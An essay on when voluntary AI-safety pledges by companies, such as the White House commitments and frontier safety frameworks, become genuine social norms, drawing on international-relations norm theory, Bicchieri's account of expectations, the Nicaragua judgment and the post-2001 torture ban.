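# When voluntary commitments become norms and when they are only public relations

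## What a voluntary commitment is, and what would make it a norm

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law required at the time. Companies make such promises about carbon emissions, working conditions in their suppliers' factories and, since 2023, the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments make them to one another. Some become norms, which are standards of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and believe they ought to follow. Others only improve the reputation of whoever made them. The difference matters in practice in the United States, where federal AI policy has often taken the form of agreements between the White House and the companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

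Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, pledge to have outside experts test every major model before release and to publish the results. For a year, both do so. Alder's directors think it would be wrong to release an untested model. Birch's directors signed because the ceremony brought good press, and they have kept testing because it costs little and journalists ask about it. The companies' records for that year match, and more detail wouldn't help tell them apart, since both motives lead to the same conduct while testing is cheap and people are watching. The companies differ in what they would do if testing delayed a lucrative release or journalists lost interest.

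A norm belongs to a group, so even if both boards fully disclosed their motives, we would not know whether outside testing has become one. Alder might be acting on a conviction that no other company shares. Birch is cynical, but it might still be responding to a real norm, if the bad press it fears reflects a general view in the industry that companies owe the public these tests.

### Promises, contracts, laws and values

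If a company breaks a contract, the other party can take it to court. Alder and Birch made their promise to the public at large, and an ordinary member of the public has no contract to enforce. A law, unlike a voluntary commitment, applies to companies that never agreed to it, and the state can punish them for disobeying. A statement of values ("we put safety first") names no specific act, so nobody can show that a company broke it.

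A single list of commitments can mix specific pledges with vague ones. In the 2023 list that became the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model more powerful than their current best, which an outsider can check. They also promised to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, including early cancer detection, but probably any AI company could claim to be doing that already.

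A voluntary commitment can also become law later. The 2023 companies intended their commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). They wrote that it may make sense to turn their promises into law over time, and that they would carry them out whether or not anyone required it, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The definition of a voluntary commitment therefore has to refer to the time the promise was made, since a later law doesn't change whether it was voluntary then.

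President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (NEPM, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). This comes close to claiming that the Accord is a norm or soon will be, but a president cannot make that true by announcing it.

### Two definitions of a norm

The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, warned that policy discussions and news coverage often call other kinds of policy instruments "norms". A signed pledge is one such instrument. If there is a norm, it consists of what people come to expect of one another afterwards.

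Political scientists mostly use the definition in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which describes a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. "Appropriate" implies an evaluation, which they call "oughtness", and that evaluation has to come from a community. "Given identity" means that the standard applies to a kind of actor, such as a state or a developer of advanced AI, whether or not a particular actor has signed anything. They add that norms vary in strength and may hold in one region without holding worldwide. Outside testing could therefore be a firm norm among a few American companies, a weak one across the industry and no norm at all elsewhere.

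The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers something more exact. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she considers situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. Take a rule R, a situation S of that type, and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who meet two conditions:

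- They know that R exists and that it applies in S.
- They prefer to follow R in S, provided they believe that enough of P follows it and that enough of P expects them to follow it. Some of them also need to believe that others may reward or punish them.

An empirical expectation is a belief that others in the group will follow the rule. A normative expectation is a belief that others think one *ought* to follow it. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, describe empirical expectations as first-order beliefs and normative expectations as second-order beliefs. The "ought" is one of obligation. Bicchieri sets aside the prudential sense, in which drivers ought to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else mainly for their own safety.

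Bicchieri's account depends mainly on the preference being conditional. A company that would keep testing even after learning that no rival tests and nobody cares is following its own moral rule, while the testing of a company that would stop depended on the expectations. Bicchieri shows the effect with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The table applies her payoffs and rankings to a company and one rival, each deciding whether to test.

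| Company | Rival | Company's payoff | Rank for a narrowly self-interested company | Rank for a norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tests | tests | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| tests | skips | 0 | 4th | 4th |
| skips | tests | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| skips | skips | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |

The self-interested company skips the test whether or not its rival tests, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The norm follower does whatever it expects its rival to do, so two norm followers may both test or both skip, depending on what each expects of the other. A public pledge could therefore matter a good deal without changing anyone's values, by giving each company a reason to expect the other to test. A company that drops its pledge after its rivals drop theirs may have been a norm follower all along, so its exit is poor evidence that the pledge was only for show.

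Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it. She separates a norm's conditional followers, who would comply if they held the right expectations, from its actual followers, who do hold them. The norm exists if there are enough conditional followers. In a hypothetical group of ten AI companies, eight would gladly test if they believed that most of the others did, but each believes that hardly anyone does. No company tests, but the norm still exists, and credible news about the others' preferences and plans might be enough to get the eight to start testing.

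Her real example is the Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. The Ik mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and thereby create a debt. They hunted alone and in secret so as not to have to share the catch. Hardly anyone was seen reciprocating, but the sneaking about makes no sense unless they recognised a norm of reciprocity. A company that labels a powerful new model a "minor update", to keep it outside a promise about major releases, may be doing much the same thing. (A norm can also outlast a fair amount of open violation, which is a separate matter from evasion.)

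The two definitions mostly agree on cases, but they leave room for dispute about pledges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* presents norms as the unplanned result of people's interaction, like a grammar. If so, signing a pledge can do little more than propose a rule. Finnemore and Sikkink give deliberate effort a larger role. They argue that many international norms, such as women's suffrage, began as domestic norms that campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, carried abroad. These views can be reconciled, because someone can write a rule on purpose and still have little control over whether others adopt the expectations that would make it a norm.

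### Whether a promise was kept, made a difference, or binds

People who ask whether a pledge "worked" may want to know whether the company kept it, whether the pledge changed how the company behaved, or whether anyone treats it as binding, and these questions can have different answers.

A promise's additionality is the part of the promised conduct that would not have happened without the promise. The Accord shows that a promise can be kept in full and still have little additionality. On 3 December 2026 the signatories agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But many AI developers already have internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring point out, and a company with a suitable team can keep this commitment without doing anything new. NEPM also reported that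 companies were already taking some of the Accord's other steps or had previously promised them.

A broken commitment can also change what a company does. Say a company that has never published a safety test report promises to publish one for each of its next five models, but publishes only three. It broke its promise, but if it would otherwise have published none, the promise still led to three reports.

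Neither result shows whether others regard the promise as binding. If rivals condemn the company for the two missing reports, they are treating the promise as binding. If they don't care, they aren't treating it as binding, and they might not have cared if the company had delivered all five. Most news coverage of pledges is about whether companies kept them, probably because that is the easiest to check. Checking additionality requires estimating what would have happened without the pledge, and checking bindingness requires observing how other people react.

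### What observers can look for

Nobody can observe an expectation directly, but Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms leave evidence because people justify themselves when they depart from one. Their example is the United States' explanation of why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary without an emerging norm against the mines. Similarly, a company that misses a promised safety report accepts the standard if it says "the report is late and will be out on Friday", and rejects it if it says "we never regarded that as a commitment". Birch's press office could write as good an apology as Alder's, but even an insincere apology indicates what the writer thinks the audience expects, so it is better evidence about the group than about the company.

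A second sign that a commitment has become a norm is that peers object when a company breaks it. In Bicchieri's account, this disapproval can range from gossip to open censure and ostracism. A rival's complaint may have a commercial motive, so objections are stronger evidence of a norm when they come from companies with nothing to gain. Peers and other outsiders also need to know what a company agreed to and be able to see when it breaks that agreement. Forlini (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release, and meant to share the details only with selected companies.

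The Accord's text is public, but its promises originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but have set no deadline for the audit to be finished. From January 2027 anyone can ask a signatory who its auditor is, but there will be no date after which the audit counts as late.

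Keeping a commitment is also better evidence of a company's motives when it is expensive. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish what are now called frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Each company also agreed to set thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Until a model comes near a threshold, keeping that promise requires little beyond staff time. The promise is tested when a finished and profitable model exceeds a threshold. Holding the model back still wouldn't prove conviction, because Birch would do the same if it expected the scandal to cost more than the lost sales, and self-interest and obligation are often present in the same decision anyway. But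 if a company keeps the promise when doing so is expensive, we can rule out any motive too weak to justify the expense.

Perhaps the clearest sign that a promise has become a norm is that people apply it to those who never made it. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting on the Accord but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports the same of the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD. Suppose that in 2027 customers and rivals ask Microsoft who its external auditor is. If Microsoft replies that it never signed anything, and everyone accepts this, the Accord is an agreement among six companies. If Microsoft feels obliged to give a name or an excuse, external audits are becoming a standard for companies of its kind. State law makes this evidence somewhat harder to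 interpret. Illinois has adopted a requirement for safety audits, Crowell & Moring note, so a non-signatory might hire an auditor for reasons unrelated to the Accord.

### The main AI pledges

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments, listed in Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023).
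- From September 2023: companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks, eleven of which appear in an earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by an AI evaluation organisation.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen organisations made the Seoul promises, set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later.
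- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

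## Whether a rule that is often broken is still a norm

When several companies break the same pledge, there may still be a norm behind it. Many political scientists and lawyers have taken this view of broken rules for forty years, and two arguments from 1986, one in a journal article and the other in a court judgment, help to explain why. On both arguments, a breach can leave a norm intact or even support it, depending on how the violator explains it and how everyone else reacts.

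### What a breach shows

Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International Organization*, argue that norms are "counterfactually valid", meaning that a norm can remain in force even where conduct contradicts it. They were writing about international regimes, the arrangements through which states coordinate their expectations about matters such as trade and money. Political scientists were explaining regimes roughly as a physicist would, by deriving a prediction from a general law, so that a contrary case could refute the law. For example, a metal that shrinks when heated refutes the claim that every metal expands. A probabilistic law takes more contrary cases to refute, but the logic is the same. In their view, norms don't work this way, because a norm doesn't cause conduct as a bullet through the heart causes death. People may act on a norm, use it to justify themselves or ignore it.

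Kratochwil and Ruggie use the example of drunk driving. One drunk driver doesn't refute the rule against it, and they argue that the rule could survive even if half the population broke it. Much depends on how the community judges the drivers and what it does about them. Researchers should therefore study the reasons violators give, their pleas for understanding and admissions of guilt, and whether others accept them. Kratochwil and Ruggie suggest that these exchanges may reveal far more about a regime's robustness than conduct alone.

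After the unrest of May 1968, France imposed emergency import restrictions and asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding". It got both from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), although Kratochwil and Ruggie say that neither the facts nor GATT law gave it any objective basis for the restrictions. Other scholars treated the episode as a case of cynicism and fading respect for the GATT. Kratochwil and Ruggie think it shows what a regime essentially is, since France felt it had to ask and its partners felt entitled to answer. Both readings fit these facts, but if respect for the rule had collapsed, other governments should soon have restricted imports without asking.

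Kratochwil and Ruggie do accept that a researcher can go by conduct alone where violations are "widespread, persistent, and unexcused". The violations have to meet all three conditions, and a government or company can easily avoid the third by offering an excuse.

### The Nicaragua judgment

The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, reasoned similarly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua had sued over American uses of force against it and American support for rebels there. The court had no jurisdiction to apply the United Nations Charter directly, so it had to decide whether customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, also prohibited force and intervention. A customary rule exists only if states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*, and it plays roughly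 the same role as normative expectations in Bicchieri's account.

States use force and interfere in one another's affairs fairly often, but the court held in paragraph 186 that a customary rule doesn't need perfect compliance. It is enough that states generally follow the rule and generally treat departures from it as breaches, not as the beginning of a new rule. If a state breaks a recognised rule but appeals to an exception within it, the appeal confirms the rule, whether or not the exception covers what the state did.

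The court then found that recent interventions on behalf of rebels had not created a new right to support a worthy opposition abroad, because the intervening states had not claimed such a right. American officials had sometimes given political reasons for intervening in other countries, such as a government's ideology or its level of armaments. But the only legal ground the United States offered was collective self-defence, the right to help another state under armed attack, which was already an exception to the rule against force. If the United States had claimed a new right and other states had agreed in principle, the law might have started to change.

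The judgment is stricter about excuses than paragraph 186 alone suggests. Paragraph 184 says that it isn't enough for states to declare their support for a rule, because practice has to confirm it. Paragraph 200 offers a way to test whether an excuse is sincere. The Charter requires a state that acts in self-defence to report this to the Security Council immediately, so a failure to report may indicate that the state didn't believe its own justification. We could test a company's excuse in a similar way. If Birch blames a missing safety report on slow outside testers, we could check whether it hired any.

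The court also requires more compliance than Kratochwil and Ruggie do. If half the population broke a rule but the community still condemned the violators, the rule could pass their test but would probably fail the court's. The court had reason to be stricter because it was deciding what the law obliges states to do.

### When argument weakens a norm

Neither text explains how a norm dies, nor does Finnemore and Sikkink's "life cycle", the best-known account of how norms develop. In its first stage, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade states to adopt a rule. The tipping point comes once about a third of states have done so, including those without which the rule can't achieve its purpose, and the rule then spreads quickly. In the last stage, states follow the rule out of habit and no longer debate it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, complain that research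 in this tradition treated established norms as stable and had little to say about decline. They think this is because constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states want and do, had been trying to convince sceptics that norms mattered at all, and a norm under attack looked like evidence for the sceptics.

Some later researchers added decline to the model. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann cite Ryder McKeown, who argued that a norm loses some of its force when someone challenges it in public, even if its defenders win. They also discuss Panke and Petersohn's *Why international norms disappear sometimes* (2012), which attributes decline to violations that nobody punishes. On that account, a norm disappears when people stop describing the new practice as a violation. Panke and Petersohn consider the norm against using mercenaries already dead, though Deitelhoff and Zimmermann point out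 that the 2012 case studies didn't investigate this last change in how people describe the practice.

Antje Wiener and her colleagues take almost the opposite view of disputes over norms. Wiener and Puetter (2009), in *The Quality of Norms is What Actors Make of It*, hold that norms are inherently open to dispute and that disputes are necessary to raise acceptance of them. Orchard and Wiener, in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, even say that norms "require regular contestation in order to work". Wiener and Puetter distinguish a norm's formal validity, which comes from a text such as a treaty, from its social recognition, which develops as members of a group deal with one another. Where a group has no shared understanding, individuals rely on their own background and experience, which Wiener and Puetter call cultural validation. Suppose two AI companies sign a pledge of "external testing", but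 one has in mind a contractor bound to secrecy and the other a government institute that publishes its results. They may have to argue for some time before the text they signed becomes a norm they agree on.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann reconcile these two camps by asking what each dispute is about. In applicatory contestation, people disagree about whether an accepted norm covers a particular case, or what it requires there. For example, a company might say its testing pledge doesn't cover a new model because the model is only a minor update. In validity contestation, people disagree about whether the norm should exist at all, as when a company calls outside testing a bad idea. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect applicatory disputes to leave a norm intact or make it more precise, unless the disputes never end, and validity disputes to weaken it.

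Their example of the harmless kind concerns the responsibility to protect, a principle that world leaders endorsed in 2005. It holds that each state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and that other states must step in if it fails to. After a tropical storm struck Myanmar and the junta refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed applying the principle there. Other governments rejected this, which clarified the norm's boundary by establishing that it didn't cover natural disasters unless the government itself was responsible for massive harm.

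By contrast, full compliance with the ban on commercial whaling was a poor guide to how widely states accepted the norm. The International Whaling Commission passed a moratorium in 1982, and by the end of the decade all commercial whaling had stopped. But some countries had stopped because the United States threatened them with sanctions, and in the following years opponents moved from disputing how the ban applied to disputing whether there should be one.

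*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) tests the theory on six cases. Four are contemporary: the bans on torture and commercial whaling, the responsibility to protect, and the duty to prosecute international crimes through the International Criminal Court. The other two, privateering (state-licensed piracy) and the transatlantic slave trade, are historical. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to stay robust when the dispute was about how to apply them and didn't become permanent. In the contemporary cases, challengers moved towards attacking a norm's validity because they felt that international institutions had treated them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead. The six cases show that the pattern occurs, but they are too few to establish how often.

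*Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) compares two of these cases more closely. In 2009 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's sitting president, Omar al-Bashir. African governments objected, the court and the UN Security Council were unresponsive, and the objections spread across the continent and became challenges to the whole system of prosecution. American disputes over torture did not spread like this. Lesch and colleagues partly credit the UN's Committee against Torture, which kept channels for disagreement open. If they are right, a pledge may break down more easily when its signatories have nowhere to argue about its meaning.

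People can also agree on what to do but disagree about why. Stimmer (2025), in *The Politics of International Norms*, separates a norm's "frame", the justification, from its "claim", the action that should follow from it. A dispute may end with agreement on both (which she calls norm clarification), on the frame alone (norm recognition), on the claim alone (norm neglect) or on neither (norm impasse). Norm neglect is the easiest to miss. If all AI companies test their models, but half say they do it only because customers ask, observers will see perfect compliance with a norm that half the group doesn't acknowledge.

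Norms also support one another. *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (Lantis and Wunderlich, 2018) compares the norm of nuclear disarmament, which belongs to the wider non-proliferation regime, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which has no regime around it. It concludes that a cluster of related norms can last even when one of them is in trouble, especially if the cluster is cohesive and backed by institutions and law. The two norms differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a pledge to hire an external auditor is probably more likely to last if customers, insurers and regulators have come to rely on the audits for other purposes.

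### Ten companies and a 70% compliance rate

Suppose ten AI companies have pledged to publish an outside test report with every major model. Each releases one this year. Seven publish a report and three do not, so compliance is 70%. The table gives three versions of what happens next.

| Version | What the three companies say | What the others do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | One says its report is late, one says its model was only an update, and one apologises | Rivals and customers criticise all three, and reject the "update" argument | The norm is probably intact |
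| (b) | Nothing | Nothing | There may be no norm |
| (c) | Outside testing is a waste of time, and they have stopped doing it | Two of the seven announce that they will stop too | The norm is probably collapsing |

In version (a), the three companies and their critics all argue as though the rule binds the companies. The excuse about an update is applicatory contestation, meaning a dispute over whether the rule applies to a particular case. Because the others reject the excuse, the next company to try it will find it harder to use. In version (c), the three companies contest the rule's validity, and two others say they will copy them. If they do, compliance will be 50% next year. The copying matters as much as the three companies' rejection of the rule. If the other seven had condemned the three and kept testing, the norm would have survived an open attack, which is fairly good evidence of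 strength.

Version (b) is the hardest to judge, because silence has more than one explanation. If everybody knew about the missing reports and nobody minded, the seven companies that published may have had their own reasons to, and the pledge may only have described what they were doing anyway. But if the other three hid their failure to publish, as the Ik hid their hunting, the norm may still exist. We would need to know whether anyone could have noticed the missing reports before treating silence as indifference.

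The compliance rate still matters. If the three companies in version (a) made the same excuses every year, or if nine companies made them, the excuses would become less convincing. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept that constant violation eventually destroys a norm, because people stop trusting that others feel bound by it.

### The torture prohibition after 2001

The ban on torture is a demanding test of these ideas because a very powerful state broke it with help from many other governments. *Breaking the Ban* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) describes the case in detail. The Convention against Torture allows no exceptions, even in an emergency. In 1999 the United States told the UN's Committee against Torture that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency ran a secret programme that held at least 119 prisoners,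 with the active cooperation of forty foreign governments and Hong Kong.

Between August 2002 and September 2003, government lawyers wrote the documents now called the torture memos. They argued that the Geneva Conventions didn't apply to the conflict in Afghanistan, and they defined torture so narrowly that the preferred interrogation methods fell outside it. They also claimed that the president could override the law and authorize torture. Meanwhile, officials publicly insisted that the United States did not torture.

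The first two arguments look applicatory, because they concern which situations and methods the rules cover. Schmidt and Sikkink nevertheless call the policy "covert validity contestation", because in their view the absence of exceptions is part of the norm's core, so anyone who claims an exception is attacking the norm itself. This also limits how far the Nicaragua judgment could help a torturer. An appeal to an exception confirms a rule only if the rule contains that exception, and the torture ban contains none. Lesch and colleagues, by contrast, look at the same memos and find no radicalisation in the American case, although they accept that an applicatory argument can conceal a deeper challenge.

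To find out whether the norm had weakened, Schmidt and Sikkink examined four dimensions of its robustness: belief in its legitimacy (which they call concordance), other states' reactions to violations, compliance, and implementation. They found little damage to belief worldwide. More than 120 countries had ratified the Convention by 2000 and 162 had by 2017, and none had withdrawn. About a quarter of the countries that joined after 2000 refused to recognise the authority of the committee that monitors it, compared with roughly one in twenty-five of those that joined earlier. Countries that take so long to join a treaty are likely to be reluctant anyway, so the higher refusal rate may not mean that belief in the norm had weakened.

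Other states' reactions became stronger. Before 2000, governments rarely objected when a country joined the Convention with reservations that undermined it. Afterwards, 26 countries filed formal objections, and Qatar withdrew its reservations, perhaps as a result.

The findings on compliance are mixed. American policy had no visible effect on global human rights trends, but states that had collaborated in the secret programme appear to have committed more abuses afterwards, especially where domestic legal safeguards were weak. Some governments criticised American hypocrisy while continuing to torture people themselves. American public opinion moved in favour of torture. The ban therefore kept its standing globally but weakened in some places, as we should expect if norms belong to groups and the groups overlap.

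### Can anything count against a norm?

If compliance and a breach followed by an excuse both count as evidence for a norm, it is hard to see what evidence could show that the norm doesn't exist. A theory that no evidence could refute explains little, and it would let a company's publicists present every broken promise as confirmation of the company's principles.

The account does rule some things out. Schmidt and Sikkink describe what erosion would have looked like: weaker general belief in the ban, wider acceptance of an exception for counterterrorism, and other states ignoring or applauding American violations. They mostly didn't find these things. The account can fail in the ten-company case too, where version (c) would be evidence against the claim that outside testing was a norm. The general remedy is to measure a norm's robustness in both speech and practice. For Deitelhoff and Zimmermann,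 a norm is stable while people still describe violations as violations and compliance remains comparatively high. It erodes when violations become widespread and people no longer call them violations.

This reply answers the charge of unfalsifiability in principle, but it leaves much to judgement. Nobody has said how high "comparatively high" is, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann concede that the level differs from norm to norm. Researchers also have no agreed way to combine the measures. If 70% of companies keep one pledge and the rest apologise profusely, while 95% keep another and nobody cares that the rest don't, I doubt that the literature settles which norm is more robust. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review of this research, finds that assessments vary widely with the concepts researchers use and have often led to competing conclusions. The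 reasoning can also become circular. If researchers classify a dispute only after seeing how it ended, they may call it applicatory because the norm survived, and then cite the survival as support for the theory.

### Can anyone trust the excuses?

Another objection is that justifications are mere talk. The political scientist Stephen Krasner described state sovereignty as "organized hypocrisy", in which governments keep professing a principle that they violate whenever they have the power and a reason to. On this view, France's request for sympathy in 1968 and the American appeal to self-defence in Nicaragua show only that governments know what they are supposed to say.

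Kratochwil and Ruggie anticipated the objection. They say that the possibility of manipulation is a reason to treat words judiciously, like any other scientific evidence, rather than ignore them. Stimmer answers the objection more fully. She assumes that governments argue strategically and may care more about winning than about reading the law correctly. But they need other governments to accept their interpretation, which limits what they can plausibly say. If a government's interpretation is accepted, others can hold the government to it later, when it has become inconvenient, even if the government offered it cynically.

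Researchers can also look for statements that people didn't expect to become public. Schmidt and Sikkink drew on 251,287 leaked American diplomatic cables, most of them from 2004 to 2008, when the controversy over torture was at its height. Foreign officials had less reason to perform in the conversations these cables report than in a UN speech, and rejection of the Bush administration's position was still one of the main trends. This is better evidence than a press release, although the officials were talking to American diplomats and may have chosen their words accordingly.

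An insincere excuse, like Birch's apology, can still be evidence of a norm, but it doesn't show that the norm restrains anyone. The Bush administration withdrew the torture memos in 2004 and replaced them with memos closer to international law, but torture continued in secret prisons until late 2007, so for three years the new wording did not make prisoners safer. Krasner's objection therefore seems right on an important point. A norm can exist, in the sense that a group believes in it, and still do very little for the people it is meant to protect.

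### Pledges that may never have been norms

Nearly all of this work studies norms that were already established. Stimmer deliberately chooses well-established international law so that she can be more confident that the rules she examines are also norms. *The stability of the nuclear nonproliferation norm* (2019) argues that a norm with fifty years of diplomacy behind it is harder to contest than a new one such as the responsibility to protect. The argument that norms survive violation explains how a norm can outlast a breach, but not whether there was a norm in the first place. Anyone who uses it to defend a pledge that companies began breaking in its first year is assuming that the pledge was already a norm, which is the point in dispute.

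The responsibility to protect is probably the nearest parallel to a new corporate pledge. It met Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold for a norm in 2005, when the world's governments endorsed it together. Critics reply that governments have applied it selectively ever since, and one critic, quoted by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, calls it "undoubtedly a great slogan though little else". Deitelhoff and Zimmermann themselves regard it as a norm, mainly because hardly anyone disputes its core. That argument is weaker for corporate pledges, because a company that has just signed one at the White House will hardly ever call it a bad idea, whatever its directors think. The lack of dispute over a pledge's validity is therefore little evidence that it is a norm.

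For a new pledge, it seems more sensible to follow the International Court of Justice and ask first whether practice generally conforms to the rule. An excuse for a breach would count in the rule's favour only if it does. General conformity shouldn't become a rigid requirement, though. Kratochwil and Ruggie point out that European states took on the full obligations of the postwar monetary system only in 1958, yet its norms had guided their policies for some years before. A pledge might similarly influence companies that don't yet comply with it, in which case we would expect to see them preparing to comply, for instance by recruiting testers or setting up an audit committee.

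It is also hard to say when violation has become "widespread" among so few companies. Six signed the White House Accord, so a single defector would be a sixth of the group. The judgment is even harder if one company is much larger or more advanced than the rest.

There may also be nobody whose job is to interpret the pledge. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) argues that violations can develop a norm when courts, commissions and expert committees decide what the norm means and whether someone has broken it. The norm against torture has such bodies. For a corporate pledge, the judges may be journalists, advocacy groups and rivals, whose opinions may not carry equal weight. Stimmer argues in a chapter of her book, *Persistence of Alternate Endings* (2025), that governments respond more to criticism at home and from states they identify with than to criticism from outsiders.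 For example, the United States, Britain and France struck Islamic State targets in Syria although Russia and China disputed their legal authority, but President Obama held back from punishing Syria's use of chemical weapons after the British Parliament refused to contribute troops. If companies behave similarly, a complaint from another leading AI developer, or from a company's own staff, would be a better sign of a norm than a complaint from a campaign group that criticises the whole industry.

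We should also expect a lot of argument about what AI pledges mean. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann predict more disputes over how a norm applies when it is vague, and when it requires action rather than restraint. Promises to test models, share information and manage severe risks are often vague, and they require action. Frequent disputes over whether a model counts as "major" would therefore be normal, even for a healthy norm. But the same vagueness also helps a company that does not intend to comply.

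A company often writes the rule it is supposed to follow. A government that dislikes the Convention against Torture has to violate it, withdraw from it or persuade other governments to change it, and others will probably notice. But a company that dislikes its own frontier safety framework can publish a new version, as Anthropic has done. If the company then follows the new version, anyone who only counts breaches will find none. To detect a change in the norm, they would have to compare the two versions and see whether other companies object to the revision or copy it.

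## How self-interest and obligation combine in compliance

Alder and Birch, the two invented AI companies, each have a single motive, but real companies seldom do. A real board might include a director who thinks outside testing is a duty, another who worries about regulators and a third who likes the publicity, and all three would vote to keep the tests. Mixed motives don't stop the promise from being a norm, but they make it hard to tell how much of the compliance would continue if the publicity stopped.

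### Two logics and three reasons to obey

March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, distinguish two explanations of behavior. Under the logic of consequences, people choose the option whose likely results best serve their aims. Under the logic of appropriateness, they ask what sort of actor they are, what sort of situation they face, and what the rules require of such an actor there. Birch's directors use the first logic when they ask whether skipping a test would save more than the bad press would cost, while Alder's directors, who ask what a responsible developer does with an untested model, may never work out the savings.

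March and Olsen think that any particular action probably involves elements of both logics. They describe four ways in which the two might fit together:

- The clearer logic wins. A company that can't predict what a pledge will cost, but knows what people expect of a responsible developer, will tend to follow the rule.
- One logic settles the main question and the other settles the details. A board might sign a pledge for commercial reasons and leave its engineers' professional standards to determine how thorough the tests are. It could also be the other way round, with a board that tests out of duty and then looks for the cheapest tester.
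- Calculation gives way to rule-following as experience builds up.
- One logic is a special case of the other. Some scholars see rules as devices that save people the trouble of negotiating afresh each time. Others see calculation as just one more rule, which certain roles require.

The third account matters most for pledges because it explains how one made for public relations could become a norm. It holds that people enter an arrangement for instrumental reasons, develop identities and rules as they work within it, and pass these on to their successors. Birch might hire a testing manager to satisfy journalists, and five years later that manager might be training recruits who have never heard the original reason. This is a hypothesis, though, and it assumes that the arrangement lasts long enough for habits to form, which might not happen if Birch dropped testing after a year.

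Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, divides the reasons for obeying a rule into three: an actor may fear punishment (coercion), expect to benefit from obeying (self-interest), or believe that the rule ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). The first two both involve calculation, but Hurd distinguishes them by their results. Coercion leaves the actor worse off than before, while self-interested compliance leaves it better off than any other available option would. Legitimacy in this sense is only a belief, so a company can regard a rule as legitimate, because of its content or because of who made it, even if the rule is a bad one.

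A compliance rate doesn't show why members comply, but Hurd expects a system that relies mainly on one reason, whether coercion, self-interest or legitimacy, to have recognisable features. Under coercion, we would expect heavy spending on surveillance and little compliance when the enforcer isn't watching. Self-interested members keep recalculating the costs and benefits and are ready to leave as soon as they find a better option. Members who regard a rule as legitimate comply out of habit and need to deliberate only to break it. If Birch's board asks for a new cost-benefit analysis of testing before every release, that suggests self-interest, even if the board approves the test every time.

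### Whether an instrumental motive disqualifies a norm

Even if Birch tests its models only because it fears bad press, norms help explain why it tests. A story about an untested model would do Birch little harm if readers didn't think that companies ought to test.

The political theorist Jon Elster, writing in the *Duke Law Journal* in 1995, makes a similar argument about politicians who present their own interests as the public good. Large parties defend majority voting by citing the country's need for stable government, while small parties defend proportional voting by citing broad representation. Elster argues that such talk cannot all be disguised self-interest, because nobody would gain by appealing to the public interest if it never moved anyone. Self-serving appeals are therefore "parasitic on genuine appeals". In the same way, Birch's fear of disapproval is some evidence that other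 people hold the standard. A company can therefore comply for instrumental reasons even when the standard is a norm in the group.

However, the argument doesn't cover every kind of reputational gain. A hospital may buy only tested models because it wants software that works, and if it changes supplier for this reason, it isn't accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The people who hold the standard may also be outside the industry. If journalists think AI companies ought to test their models and the companies don't think so, there may be a norm among journalists about AI companies but none among the companies.

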